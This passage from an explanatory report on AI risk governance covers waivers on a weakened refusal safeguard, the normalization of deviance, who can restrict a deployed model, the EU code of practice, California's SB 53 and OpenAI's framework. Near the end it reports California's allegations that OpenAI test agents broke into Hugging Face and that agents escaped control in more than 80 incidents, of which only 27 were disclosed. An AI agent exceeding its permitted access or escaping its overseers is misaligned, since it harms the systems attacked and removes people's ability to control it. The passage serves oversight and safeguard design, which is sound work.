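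| Add a temporary barrier: suspend any account flagged twice until someone reviews it | Works immediately, despite the queue | Suspends some honest users, and adds little if all the flags come from B2 |
| Continue for three days under a waiver | Gives staff time to test B1 without disrupting customers | B1 may be giving almost no protection |

They decide to combine the last three. New accounts get the old model from that day, and the automatic suspensions continue until no flag is more than 24 hours old. Existing customers keep the new model for three days while staff test B1. If B1 fails the test, or there is no result when the waiver expires, everyone goes back to the old model automatically.

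The decision is reasonable but not the safest available. Suppose four fifths of serious attempts come from new accounts. If the new model hardly refuses, restricting those accounts cuts the expected number of top events from 2.5 to 0.7 a year, even without counting the automatic suspensions. That leaves about a 0.6 per cent chance of a top event in three days. Withdrawing the new model from everyone would reduce the chance to 0.2 per cent. If the test took a month, the chances would be about 6 and 2 per cent, and the case for full withdrawal would be much stronger.

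The refusal test comes first in the repair plan because it resolves a tenfold uncertainty. The release procedure can wait until the following week, but if nobody changes it, the team will have the same problem at the next launch.

One meeting is too short to examine every barrier in depth. Johnson and colleagues suggest discussing known problems at every meeting and rotating the detailed reviews so that the meetings cover every barrier in, for example, a year. A developer that replaces its model every few months should complete the rotation for each release.

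### How waivers become normal

A single three-day waiver adds little risk, but it can make the next one easier to approve. The sociologist Diane Vaughan described this process in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the space shuttle that broke apart shortly after launch in January 1986, killing all seven people on board.

Rubber O-rings sealed the joints in the shuttle's booster rockets. The design assumed that hot gas would not damage them, but engineers found damage after the second flight, in 1981. Their tests suggested that a ring could still seal with worse damage, so they accepted the risk. More damage followed on later flights, and engineers and managers came to treat it as normal. In 1985, after a more serious case, NASA's booster manager placed a formal constraint on further launches, then waived it for each flight that followed, including Challenger's last.

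Vaughan called this process the "normalization of deviance". She argued that managers had mostly followed NASA's procedures, but had used each decision as the starting point for the next. She rejected the popular explanation that they had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule. The presidential commission that investigated the accident also found that NASA had no system to ensure that all levels of management considered such waivers.

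Every safe flight seemed to confirm that the damage was acceptable. The developer in the running example could make the same mistake. Even if the new model almost never refused, ten waivers like the one above would pass without a top event about 94 per cent of the time, so the team would learn nothing about B1 from ten apparent successes.

Three rules can make this drift harder:

- **Every waiver has an expiry date.** The safer setting returns automatically on that date, so continuing requires a new decision and stopping does not.
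- **Each threat line can have only one waiver at a time.** Otherwise, two waivers that each double a barrier's failure probability would together quadruple the risk on the line.
- **Each renewal needs approval from a higher level.** The head of safeguards might approve the first waiver, the chief executive the first renewal and a board committee the second. Each request should compare the barrier with its original design, not with its state at the last waiver.

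Senior people may understand the technical details less well, but having to ask the board gives staff a reason to repair the barrier instead. Staff could avoid the rules by letting a waiver lapse and opening a new one the next day, or by not recording a waiver at all. The developer can count any new waiver on the same barrier within 90 days as a renewal, and regularly compare the log with the safeguards' actual settings.

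### Who can restrict a model

These rules need somebody with the power to restrict a model that is already in use. In *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, Carlucci and colleagues found no such person named in AI companies' public documents.

The gap is narrower than this suggests. In the paper's table, the executive who can authorise temporary internal use before a full audit also makes broader decisions that can authorise or restrict the scope of deployment. But there is no named person to act when doubts arise about a model already in use. The public documents also don't describe how the executive would learn that a restriction was needed.

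A developer can make restricting a model easier than expanding its use. The safeguards lead on duty could be allowed to move users to the old model at any hour without approval, while restoring the new model would require a passing test and the head of safety's approval. Some restrictions will be unnecessary, but most of these will reduce service for only a few hours. The developer should also practise the switch, for example by moving a small share of traffic each month, because an untested fallback may not work.

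### European law

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of the most advanced general-purpose models. They can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice published in July 2025. *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among the signatories. xAI has signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta is not on the list.

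The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. It can request information, demand access to models and order recalls, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice*. Models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By late November, the Commission was also questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents, according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*.

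The code's detailed rules are in its *Safety & Security Chapter*, which the Future of Life Institute reproduces online. Before release, a developer must explain why a model's risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. If one of these conditions occurs, the developer must update its report on the model. Many of these conditions would appear as escalation factors on a bow-tie.

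A developer must also reassess its whole safety framework if weakened safeguards have materially changed, or are likely to change, a model's risks. If the risks are no longer acceptable, it must restrict, withdraw or recall the model as necessary, and reassess the risks before it proceeds. The developer in the running example would already have trouble complying, because the code requires a full risk assessment before release. It could reuse earlier results only where they still applied, and the results of a refusal test on a different model probably would not apply.

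The code accommodates both sides of the scoring dispute. Developers may express a risk estimate in words, such as "moderate", but the capability tiers they use to judge whether a risk is acceptable must be measurable.

The code is less clear about who can restrict a model. It requires developers to assign responsibility for overseeing risk, managing it, monitoring it and checking that the process works. Under the arrangement that the code presumes adequate, the executives who manage risk also run activities such as research or product development, but the executive who monitors risk cannot. The code does not explicitly give this independent monitor power to restrict a model. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) describes the measure on assigning these responsibilities as the part of the code's rules on responsibility that most needs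 clarification, and provides a checklist for it.

### Californian law

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the National Law Review's *California Enacts SB 53* (2025). Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2025) notes that the state's Attorney General can seek civil penalties. The table compares the code with the text of the law in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025).

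| Event | EU code | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| A safeguard weakens | Reassess if the risks have materially changed, and restrict or withdraw the model if necessary | No separate duty, but the developer must follow its own published framework |
| The developer releases a new model | Complete a full risk assessment and report to the AI Office | Review the safeguards as part of the decision, and publish a summary of the risk assessment |
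| The developer changes its framework | Give the AI Office the new version within five business days | Publish material changes, with reasons, within 30 days |
| A serious incident occurs | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |

The code sets a two-day limit for reporting serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure and a five-day limit for serious cybersecurity breaches. Under SB 53, most reportable incidents involve actual harm, and neither an untested B1 nor a backlog in B3 would be reportable.

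SB 53 may not cover the running example's top event. Its definition of catastrophic risk includes a model giving expert help with biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons, but it includes cyberattacks only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight. Helping a human carry out a cyberattack therefore appears to fall outside the definition, although the definition might cover an agent that carried out most of an attack alone.

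The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about how a developer follows its framework. A developer that publicly calls B1 effective when it has no data could therefore face legal trouble even if no attack follows.

California is suing OpenAI, claiming that its safeguards fall short of its promises. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a cybersecurity test. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI deliberately omits or removes protections while experimenting with models, and that it tested the models behind the break-in in a flawed environment without proper oversight. Testers can have good reasons to turn off a model's refusals, but isolation and monitoring then become the main barriers.

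California alleges that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents in more than 80 incidents during testing but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and wants court orders and penalties of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. It still has to prove these allegations.

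### OpenAI's framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is meant to be both the framework that SB 53 requires and a public summary of the one that the EU code requires. OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is too high unless further safeguards reduce that risk enough. It records the conditions under which its case for a model may no longer hold, and reassesses the framework at least once a year.

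OpenAI has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a danger threshold because the company could not rule this out. This is a sensible way to handle missing data, and the team in the running example could do the same for B1 by assuming that the new model rarely refuses.

OpenAI's wording on routine updates is weaker than the code's. The code requires signatories to update the report on their most capable models every six months, with a few exceptions, including when the model's capabilities, tendencies, tools and access are all unchanged. OpenAI's version mentions only material changes to capabilities. A model that starts complying with more harmful requests has changed its tendencies but not its capabilities, so a weakened B1 might not trigger the six-monthly update. OpenAI would still have to update the report if the change materially undermined its case for acceptable risk.

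The framework makes the board of OpenAI's Irish company responsible for oversight under the EU code, and response teams responsible for containing incidents. It does not name a person who can restrict a released model at short notice. For more detail on deployment decisions, it refers readers to the Preparedness Framework, which gives OpenAI's leaders the final say.

Outsiders also have little way of knowing how often a company uses such powers or how many waivers are in force. Carlucci and colleagues note that current AI regulation generally does not require developers to disclose how their safeguards perform in daily use. They propose publishing combined or redacted figures and giving the full data to an auditor in confidence, since a detailed list of exceptions would also help attackers. The public might then learn that a developer had six waivers in force, the oldest of them four months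 old, while the auditor could see which barriers they affected.
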